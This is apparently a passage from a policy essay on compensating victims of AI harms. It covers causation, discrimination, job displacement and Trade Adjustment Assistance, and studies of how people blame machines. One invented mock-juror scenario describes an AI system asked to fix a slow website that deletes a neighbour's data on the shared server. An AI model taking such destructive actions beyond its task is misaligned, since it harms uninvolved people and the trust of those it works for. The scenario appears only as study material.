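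Causation is the greater difficulty. Suppose that 4 per cent of adults become seriously depressed each year, that 5 per cent of people who talk to chatbots for hours a day do, and that chatbots cause the whole difference. Out of a million heavy users, 50,000 would become depressed, 10,000 of them because of a chatbot. Each of the 50,000 could show only a one in five chance that a chatbot was responsible, and civil courts normally require better than even odds. A fund for AI victims could not identify the 10,000 either. It could pay all 50,000 a fifth of their losses, but that would underpay the 10,000 and pay the other 40,000 for illnesses that chatbots did not cause. A health service could treat all 50,000 without having to work out whose depression a chatbot had caused.

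The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) likens harms such as chatbot-induced psychosis to a public health crisis. It recommends spending money from settlements with technology companies on public education, independent research and enforcement. Such spending suits harm spread thinly over many people, but it would be a poor substitute for compensation in cases like those that Character Technologies settled, where families complained about particular children's conversations.

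### Discrimination and false accusations

Suppose 100 equally qualified people, 40 of them women, apply for ten jobs. The employer's software rejects every woman because it was trained on records of mostly male hires. With fair software, each applicant would have had a one in ten chance. If the job was worth an extra $20,000 to each applicant, each woman lost a chance worth $2,000. About 36 of the 40 would not have got the job anyway, but the employer discriminated against all 40. A scheme that paid only for financial loss would either pay most of them nothing or pay each of them $2,000 for the lost chance, and neither would compensate them for the discrimination itself.

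The rejected applicants also need a ruling that the employer acted unlawfully and an order for it to stop. A no-fault fund cannot provide either, so they would lose much of their remedy if it replaced lawsuits.

False accusations raise the same problem. If a chatbot falsely tells parents that a teacher has a conviction for assault, a fund could replace her lost salary, but the parents would still believe the accusation. She needs a public correction, and perhaps a court's declaration that the statement was false. Accident insurance such as New Zealand's would not help her, because she has no physical injury.

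The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined why such remedies are hard to get. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), the committee calls the law "patchy and confused". Its examples include software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people.

People often do not know that AI affected them. In the hearing *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Ellen Lefley of the law reform charity JUSTICE told the committee that people have a right to information about automated decisions, but no equivalent right when a human also takes part. An employer could therefore hide its software's role by having a manager approve each rejection. The committee wants organisations to disclose and explain any use of AI that could significantly affect people.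 In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it adds that having a human in the process does not make their involvement meaningful.

People who do find out may still struggle to hold anyone responsible. The committee objects that large developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, even though these users are often less able to spot or prevent harm. To address a similar problem inside firms, a draft bill from the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, would protect employees from personal liability for discrimination if they had relied on their employer's AI system.

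Cost is another obstacle. Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises a parliamentary committee's discussions, in which participants said that law firms turn down hundreds of enquiries about discrimination in services for each case they accept. Damages are modest, so most claimants represent themselves.

A compensation fund would do little for an applicant who does not know that software rejected her, because she would not know to claim. The committee's report makes 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*), and the main ones are an AI Bill and a single regulator with power to punish companies. The government made no commitments by the deadline for its response, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

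### Losing a job when nobody did wrong

Helen, who is 55, earns $70,000 a year translating technical manuals. Her employer buys an AI system and closes her department, and the best job she can find pays $45,000. Over ten years she loses $250,000, which is more than many people lose through a physical injury.

Yet nobody has wronged Helen. Her employer gave proper notice, and the AI company sold a cheaper product. She has no right to make customers keep buying her work, just as ice sellers had no right to stop people buying refrigerators. She therefore has no claim in corrective justice. She would have one if her employer had broken her contract or chosen her for dismissal because of her age. If the AI company had copied her translations without permission, she might also have a claim over the copying. But a colleague who lost the same job but whose work nobody copied would have no such claim.

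So Helen is more like Carol than Nora, because she has a large loss and nobody to sue. Distributive justice may still give her a strong claim. When she trained as a translator thirty years ago, she could not reasonably have foreseen that AI would replace her, so luck egalitarians would call her loss bad brute luck. Other people also gain from the change that hurt her. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor argued that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and compensate those who lost income, so that nobody ended up worse off. Similarly, if replacing Helen saved her employer and its customers $60,000 a year, they could cover her $25,000 annual loss and still be $35,000 better off.

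### What happened to Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States tried to do this for workers hurt by trade. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs because of imports, and it later extended the programme to some whose employers had moved production abroad. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces the programme's history. President Kennedy argued that workers injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact". Supporters also hoped the assistance would reduce opposition to free trade. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms*, Congress historically renewed and expanded the assistance alongside laws that cut tariffs.

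Kennedy's argument is stronger for trade than for AI, because the government helped to cause the job losses by lowering tariffs. The government plays a smaller part when Helen's employer buys software, though tax breaks for data centres increase its involvement. The political argument is a weak guide to justice, since it favours workers who can swing elections over those who need help most.

Equitable Growth also supports such programmes on the grounds that losing a job, an income and a standing in the community is a distinct kind of harm. This explains why Helen might need more than a young person who has never had a well-paid job, but not why the cause of the job loss should matter.

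The programme eventually offered training, help with job searches and relocation, and up to 130 weeks of income support. Workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job could receive wage insurance, which covered part of the difference in pay. The programme has served more than five million workers since 1974, according to *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024).

Workers first had to show that trade had cost them their jobs. For more than six years officials approved none of the 26 applications, partly because the law required imports resulting from trade agreements to be the major cause of the job losses. Congress relaxed the test in 1974, and officials approved help for nearly 700,000 workers in 1980. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 per cent in 1980 to below 15 per cent in the next two years. A worker's chances of getting help evidently depended on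 the officials as well as on the cause of the job loss.

The economist Benjamin Hyman tested whether the programme worked by using differences between the investigators who ruled on petitions. Some approved far more petitions from the same industry than others did, so similar workers received different decisions. He found that workers who retrained through the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though they gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training. The gains faded in states where training was short.

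An influential 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica was much more negative, estimating the programme's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. But it followed workers for only four years, during a severe recession, and its participants may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not observe. Hyman's method handles that last problem better. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive also compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance, and found that it raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and brought in more government revenue than it cost.

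These are good reasons to think such help can work, but the programme reached too few people. Imports from China may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Each year from 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers, and fewer than 50,000 began training. The studies also don't show that training or wage insurance works better for people hurt by trade than for other unemployed workers.

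Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. Its funding fell from $466 million in 2023 to $29 million in 2024, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Workers covered by earlier approvals keep a lifelong right to training, so any of the 1,200 people who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016 can still claim it, but someone who loses a job to imports today cannot. In March 2026, House Democrats introduced a bill to revive the programme, which is still in committee according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

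### Why help only workers displaced by AI?

Victor, a cook who earns $30,000 a year, loses his job in the same week as Helen because his hotel's owner retires and closes the hotel. If a special scheme replaced half the wages people lost to AI, Helen would receive $35,000 a year while she looked for work. Victor would get only ordinary unemployment benefits, although he earned less and may have no savings. Equitable Growth calls such a difference perverse. The objection goes back at least to 1973, when President Nixon proposed phasing out trade assistance and paying all unemployed workers more generous benefits.

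Helen's supporters could reply that AI has reduced demand for translators everywhere, while Victor can cook in another kitchen. That difference may well justify giving her more help with retraining, but a general scheme could offer the same help to anyone whose occupation is shrinking, including coal miners. Equitable Growth similarly argues that most assistance should be universal, supplemented by special help for people hurt by a new kind of shock.

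Anyone running a scheme limited to AI would also have to decide which job losses AI caused. Helen's employer might have closed her department anyway after losing a large customer. Another translator might lose her job because her employer refused to use AI and lost business to a cheaper competitor. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

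One of the six bills that GovAI reviews would require employers to state in notices of mass layoffs whether AI was a substantial factor and to estimate what share of the job losses it caused, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. The bill also calls for a study to design a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program". The notices could produce useful statistics. But if benefits or a levy depended on them, employers could blame AI to help their former workers get benefits, or blame something else to reduce the levy they owed.

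Several American proposals from 2026 combine general and special help. In October Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft bill that would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). Helen and Victor could both gain from this. But the bill would also create "Transition Wages" to support workers displaced by AI while they retrain (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Victor could not claim those, even if he needed retraining as much as Helen. A separate tax on data centres would help pay for assistance to workers.

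Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, emphasises who profits from AI. In Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the civil rights leader Al Sharpton, who supports the bill, says that companies profiting from AI have "an obligation to the workers that technology displaces". As with a levy for injuries, charging companies for this reason need not limit who receives the money. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities as the economy changes, which might cover Victor.

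Other proposals rely more on general protection for workers. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would guarantee a basic unemployment benefit nationwide and add federal wage insurance. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". Blake notes that AI has not yet caused widespread unemployment. Congress could therefore set up a general scheme before a large group of AI claimants has special benefits to defend.

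### An attack that causes every kind of loss

Victims of a large attack are a group only because the same event hurt them. Suppose a hostile state uses AI agents to shut down a city's power for two weeks in winter. A patient dies when his ventilator fails, a nurse suffers lasting trauma, a shopkeeper loses her frozen stock, and a struggling warehouse closes and lays off its staff. The attackers wronged the patient directly, and his family could probably prove what killed him. The warehouse workers would find it harder to prove that their employer would have survived without the blackout.

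General insurance would also treat them differently. The patient's family might have life insurance and the warehouse workers could claim unemployment benefits, but the shopkeeper's policy might exclude acts of war. The case for a special fund would be much the same as after September 11th and would not depend on whether AI was used.

### Different claims under one name

The term "AI victim" covers several moral categories, and each also includes people whom AI never harmed. Nora's claim is like Bill's, and the women rejected by the software have the same complaint as women rejected by a prejudiced manager. Helen's claim is closer to Victor's than to Nora's, because Helen and Victor both lost their income without anyone wronging them.

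A defender of the single category could point out that hidden AI systems make many different harms hard to trace, which is a good reason to have one office investigate them. The Joint Committee's proposed regulator would be the central place to raise concerns about AI use. If it could also obtain companies' records, it could tell a patient whether software had recommended the wrong dose, and a job applicant whether software had rejected her. The patient might then need years of care, while the applicant might need a court ruling that the employer had discriminated against her.

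## Why people disagree about who deserves compensation

People can agree that the patient needs care and the applicant needs a ruling, and still disagree about whether AI victims should have a fund of their own. Some of this disagreement is about facts. Two legislators might both think that wrongdoers should pay for the harm they do, but one believes that carelessness causes 95 per cent of AI injuries and the other believes it causes 40 per cent. The first expects that a fund that never investigated fault would almost always be paying for injuries caused by carelessness, while the second expects it would often pay for other injuries. They may therefore vote differently, but good accident data could lead them to agree, and so could evidence about whether firms test their products less once a fund replaces lawsuits.

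People could agree on the accident data and still disagree about who deserves compensation, because they hold different principles. Someone who cares most about repairing wrongs will put Nora and Bill first, while someone who cares most about need will treat Nora, Bill and Carol alike. Someone who cares most about choice will hesitate to compensate Leo, who told his chatbot to play down his chest pain.

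People also react to how a loss happened, often before reasoning about it. A driverless car blinding a pedestrian is a more striking story than a case of meningitis. If that is why someone wants to pay Nora more than Carol, they may be mistaking their reaction for a moral principle.

### Unusual misfortunes

In 1986 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller published norm theory, which holds that abnormal events provoke stronger reactions because people can easily imagine the normal thing happening instead. In the same year Miller and Cathy McFarland tested whether this affects how much compensation people recommend. They told about 160 students that a robber had shot a man in a shop. In one version the man was in his usual shop, and in the others he was in a shop he rarely visited. Students recommended more compensation when he rarely visited the shop, with an average score of 5.37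 against 4.52.

This result has not held up well. Kutscher and Feldman (2018), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, repeated the experiment twice, with 342 Americans each time. They had to reconstruct the story because the original article did not print all of it. Participants read that the man had lost the use of his right arm, and chose an award on a scale from nothing to $1 million, with each point worth $100,000. On that scale, the original gap would be $85,000. The new gaps were about $23,000 and $21,000, and neither was statistically significant. The margins of error are consistent with a small effect, but not with one as large as the original estimate.

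Participants did think the man would feel more regret if he had been in the unusual shop. They apparently found his misfortune more poignant in that case but did not think he should get more money. Kutscher and Feldman suggest that people setting an award may try to judge the harm objectively, as a judge or juror would.

Other experiments did find an effect on compensation. In the two studies in *A Tale of 2 Curries* (1992), people awarded more to an accident victim when exceptional circumstances came before the accident. They also judged whoever caused the accident to be more negligent and set a higher fine. The failed replications are a reason to treat these older results with caution.

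In *Judgements of compensation for misfortune*, Ritov and Baron studied surprise in the cause of an injury rather than in the victim's habits. For example, when a fallen tree blocks the track, a train passenger might be hurt because the emergency brake failed, or because it worked and threw her across the carriage. Three questionnaire studies asked people how much a third party should pay an accident victim. They tended to favour more compensation when a safety routine had failed than when it had worked. Baron and Ritov have also found that people tend to favour more compensation for an injury caused by people than for the same injury from a natural cause.

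When a third party pays, nobody is punished, so the wish to make a wrongdoer pay cannot easily explain the difference in compensation. The passenger's medical bills are the same whether the brake failed or worked. But people may take a failed brake as a sign that somebody neglected it, and some may want to give the passenger extra for that.

### Who seems deserving

Research on welfare benefits offers another account of why people favour some claimants. In 2000 the sociologist Wim van Oorschot set out five criteria that people use to judge who deserves help:

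- **Control:** whether the hardship was outside the person's control.
- **Attitude:** whether the person seems grateful and compliant.
- **Reciprocity:** whether the person has contributed to others or is trying to.
- **Identity:** whether the person belongs to the same group as those judging.
- **Need:** how badly the person needs help.

These criteria describe how people judge, not how they ought to judge. Control, reciprocity and need resemble principles that philosophers defend, such as the luck egalitarian's concern with choice. Attitude and identity are much harder to defend, because a blind woman does not need less rehabilitation if she is rude to the claims officer or comes from abroad.

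Nora and Carol should score equally on control and need, and none of the criteria favours Nora just because software was involved. But people may apply the criteria unevenly. They may assume that nobody could have avoided an AI accident and that a sick person must have done something unhealthy. Identity may also help Helen, the translator whose job AI replaced, more than Victor, the cook whose hotel closed. Legislators and journalists also work with words, and some may fear that AI will replace them next.

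People who share a principle can also disagree about how it applies to a case. One person may think Ruth had no control over the chatbot's mistake about her eye, while another may think she could have called a doctor. Both are applying the criterion of control, but they disagree about what Ruth could reasonably have done.

### Blame for machines and for the people behind them

Blame and compensation are different, but blame often affects who pays. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 participants to find out what makes people blame AI systems, their developers and their users. They first tested whether people would blame a system less, or blame the humans behind it more, if it explained its decisions. Simple explanations made no difference. But when an explanation was plainly discriminatory, for instance because it mentioned race,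 people blamed the developers and users more, though not the machine.

In general, how unfair a decision seemed mainly affected blame for developers, while how harmful it seemed had more effect on blame for users. Neither had much effect on blame for the machine, which depended mostly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame machines at all. Those who thought it did blamed machines about as much as they blamed people. Two people could therefore agree about everything an AI system and its makers had done and still disagree about how much to blame the system.

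In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much the users and developers of machines should pay in damages in 37 scenarios. Participants expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. The amounts varied greatly between scenarios, depending partly on how morally wrong the events seemed and whether they had victims. The study does not show whether people would give a victim of AI more than someone with the same injury from another cause.

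Judges also treat machines differently from people. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, by Rachlinski and Wistrich, reports data from 967 American trial judges. One of its studies, described in an excerpt on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, involved a taxi that hit a pedestrian who was texting while jaywalking. Half the judges read that sunlight reflecting off a building had fooled a self-driving taxi's sensors, and the other half that the same reflection had distracted a human driver. On average, the judges assigned 52 per cent of the fault to the self-driving taxi but only 43 per cent to the human-driven one.

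That leaves the pedestrian with an average of 48 per cent of the fault when a computer was driving and 57 per cent when a person was, though she was equally careless and equally hurt in both cases. Many American states refuse damages to anyone who bears more than half the fault. At those averages, a pedestrian who lost $1 million in such a state would receive $520,000 if a computer was driving and nothing if a person was.

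Rachlinski and Wistrich link such results to a naturalness bias, a tendency to react worse to injuries from artificial sources. But people do not always judge machines more harshly. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) found that when a human and a machine shared control of a car, people blamed the machine less if both made mistakes. They warn that juries may therefore fail to hold the makers of such cars to a high enough standard. If the public sympathizes more with a robotaxi's victim than with the victim of a partly automated car, its reaction is a poor guide to which of them a fund should pay.

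### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

An American court cannot make an AI system pay, because the system is not a legal person. If jurors blame it anyway, they have to shift that blame elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that tracked where that blame went.

They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They taught each of them simplified legal tests of carelessness, causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, in which the victim always lost $100,000:

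- A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system. A scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that kidnappers had taken her.
- A man with a kidney condition followed a friend's diet plan, which an AI system had written, and added a fast that the friend suggested. He ignored the AI system's warning to see a doctor first.
- An editor uploaded a novelist's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which later reproduced long passages for other users. The novelist lost his book deal.
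- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website. It deleted the data of a neighbour who shared the server and had not backed anything up.

In the first phase, participants divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself. In the second, they learned that the system could not bear legal fault and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the effect as they typed.

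Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants found it at fault in about 40 per cent of judgments about the manuscript and 37 per cent of those about the deleted data, where the system had clearly helped to cause the loss. The figure was 16 per cent for the fake kidnapping, where nobody knew whether the AI system had made the recording, and just under 10 per cent for the diet, which was safe without the fast. Participants who thought everyday AI systems were more able to plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to blame the one in the story.

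### Two ways to measure a leak

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI system's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. Three participants' answers illustrate how they measured it. In the manuscript case, all three first assigned 10 per cent to the novelist, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI system, then reassigned the system's 15 per cent in different ways.

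| Second division | Novelist | Company | Editor | Novelist recovers if both can pay | Novelist recovers if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The last two columns apply a rule that deducts the victim's share of the fault and makes each defendant pay only its own share.

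The first participant gave the system's whole share to the company. The second scaled the other parties' shares up to total 100, keeping roughly their original proportions. The third more than doubled the novelist's share and reduced the company's, although the only new information was that the AI system could not be at fault.

On the absolute measure, the company should take all of the system's share, and anything that goes elsewhere counts as leaked, as it did for the second and third participants. Blame leaked in this sense in 71 of the 97 judgments that had assigned fault to the AI system, or 73 per cent. The proportional measure allows the remaining shares to grow in proportion, so only the third participant counts. On this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 per cent. This total excludes two judgments that had given the system all the fault, because they left no proportions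 to preserve. Both measures ignore very small changes.

The choice between the two figures depends on what the law should do with the AI system's share of fault. American courts add an employee's share to the employer's. If an AI system is like an employee, that rule applies, and mock jurors departed from it 73 per cent of the time. But when a defendant cannot pay, courts usually divide that defendant's share among everyone else in proportion to their fault, as the second participant did. The lower figure is better evidence of a psychological effect, because arithmetic alone explains much of the higher one.

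Leakage to the victim was even less common. On the proportional measure, it happened in 13 of the 389 judgments in the main analysis, or about 3 per cent. But a victim who is found even 1 per cent at fault receives no damages in the few American states that apply contributory negligence.

The experiment has other limits. Everyone in the sample had at least a bachelor's degree and had already completed at least 100 studies on Prolific. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, some perhaps because the training questions were difficult. Unlike real jurors, participants didn't hear evidence or argue with each other. All four victims had contributed to their own losses, so it was easy to give them more of the blame. That would be much harder with Nora. Every participant learned that the AI system could not be at fault, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed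 their minds anyway.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability when a company and a user have both been careless with generative AI. Under the third participant's figures, the novelist would then receive $75,000 from the company instead of $30,000 if the editor had no money. The rule would not help when blame shifted only to the victim, and it would operate within tort law, without a compensation fund.

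The last phase tested whether jurors would change their findings to suit such rules. Only 10 of 258 judgments moved across a threshold that mattered under the rule the participant had learned, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned rules without thresholds. One participant who had put the company's fault at 10 per cent raised it to 51, exactly enough to make the company liable for the editor's share too. None of those who crossed a threshold and explained why mentioned the money, and most gave a new argument or assumption about the case. There were very few of them, but they show how a disagreement about the right outcome can look like a disagreement about facts.

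### Do striking causes distort judgment?

These findings suggest an argument against special regimes. Many people feel that a victim of AI has a stronger claim than someone with the same injury from a familiar cause. If they feel this because AI is new, artificial or easy to picture, the feeling is poor evidence of a moral difference, since none of those features affects what a victim has lost or what anyone owes her. The feeling would also be an unstable basis for a law, because robotaxis will probably seem ordinary in twenty years, when their victims will still need as much care as they do now.

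The argument weakens only the support for a special regime that comes from intuition. It does not affect the case for compensating people whose legal protection the state has removed, or for letting two groups trade rights to their mutual advantage, because neither depends on feelings about robotaxis. The evidence for the argument is also mixed. Miller and McFarland's effect on compensation did not replicate, and the experiments on AI measured blame, fault and damages, not whether people would choose a fund for AI victims over one for everybody with the same injury.

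A defender of special regimes can also reply that people pay attention to causes because they often reveal wrongs. Properly maintained safety systems seldom fail, so a failure is a reason to suspect neglect. Even the judges may have had a good reason to treat the two taxis differently. Sunlight dazzles a driver in a moment, but a company has years to test its sensors against reflections and can protect every car it runs with one correction. If the judges were thinking of this, some of the gap between 43 and 52 per cent is due to what each defendant could have prevented.

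Several results fit this reply. Lima and colleagues' participants blamed developers more for unfair decisions, and the mock jurors blamed the AI system most where it had helped to cause the loss. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports that people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers in five of six otherwise identical accidents. In the sixth, they blamed the human driver much more, and a follow-up experiment found that this depended on how far the human could have foreseen the incident. If people merely disliked machines, they would have blamed the car more in the sixth accident too.

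The reply is much less convincing about the man in the unusual shop. His choice of shop has no bearing on whether anyone wronged him, so the only reason to pay him extra would be that his story is poignant. The headlines that a robotaxi crash attracts have no bearing on whether anyone was wronged either. And if extra compensation is a response to wrongs, Bill should get as much of it as Nora, and Omar should get none.

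### Evidence that could separate the two

An experiment could separately vary what caused an injury and how much carelessness was involved. Each participant would read about one person who had gone blind and decide how much a public fund should pay that person. The loss would be the same in every case. Whoever caused the injury would pay nothing, so participants could not use the award to punish or deter. The two explanations predict different results, shown here with invented figures.

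| Cause of the blindness | If people respond to wrongs | If people respond to novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, careless company | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Robotaxi, careful company | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Ordinary taxi, careless driver | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Ordinary taxi, careful driver | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Participants would have to believe that the careful company was careful. Otherwise they might award its victim more money because they suspected a hidden wrong, which would look like a response to novelty. Researchers could check by asking participants how likely they thought it was that someone had made a mistake. Real awards would probably show some of both patterns, and the experiment could estimate how much each contributes.

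It would also help to repeat the study in cities where robotaxis have run for years and in cities where they have just arrived, to see whether people are responding to novelty or to wrongs. A response to novelty should be weaker where people see the cars every day, while a response to wrongs should be about equally strong in both groups of cities, as long as participants read the same facts about the company.

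Nguyen and colleagues' experiment could use a similar comparison. Some participants would read that a runaway horse or an untraceable contractor had caused the damage, and would then learn that they could not assign any fault to the horse or contractor. If they shifted as much blame to the victim as participants did in the AI cases, the problem would extend to any case with a missing defendant, and a remedy limited to AI would be too narrow.

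To test support for a special fund directly, researchers could describe Nora to one group, Carol to another, and both women to a third. Kutscher and Feldman warn that showing two cases together can exaggerate a reaction. When they asked which of two drivers would feel more regret after being robbed by a hitchhiker, 92 per cent of participants chose the one who almost never picked anyone up. Comparing two compensation cases might instead make people treat them more equally. If participants who saw only one woman gave Nora more, but those who saw both gave each the same, most people would probably not defend the difference once they noticed it. If those who saw both also gave Nora more, researchers could ask them why, and then see whether they gave Bill the same amount.
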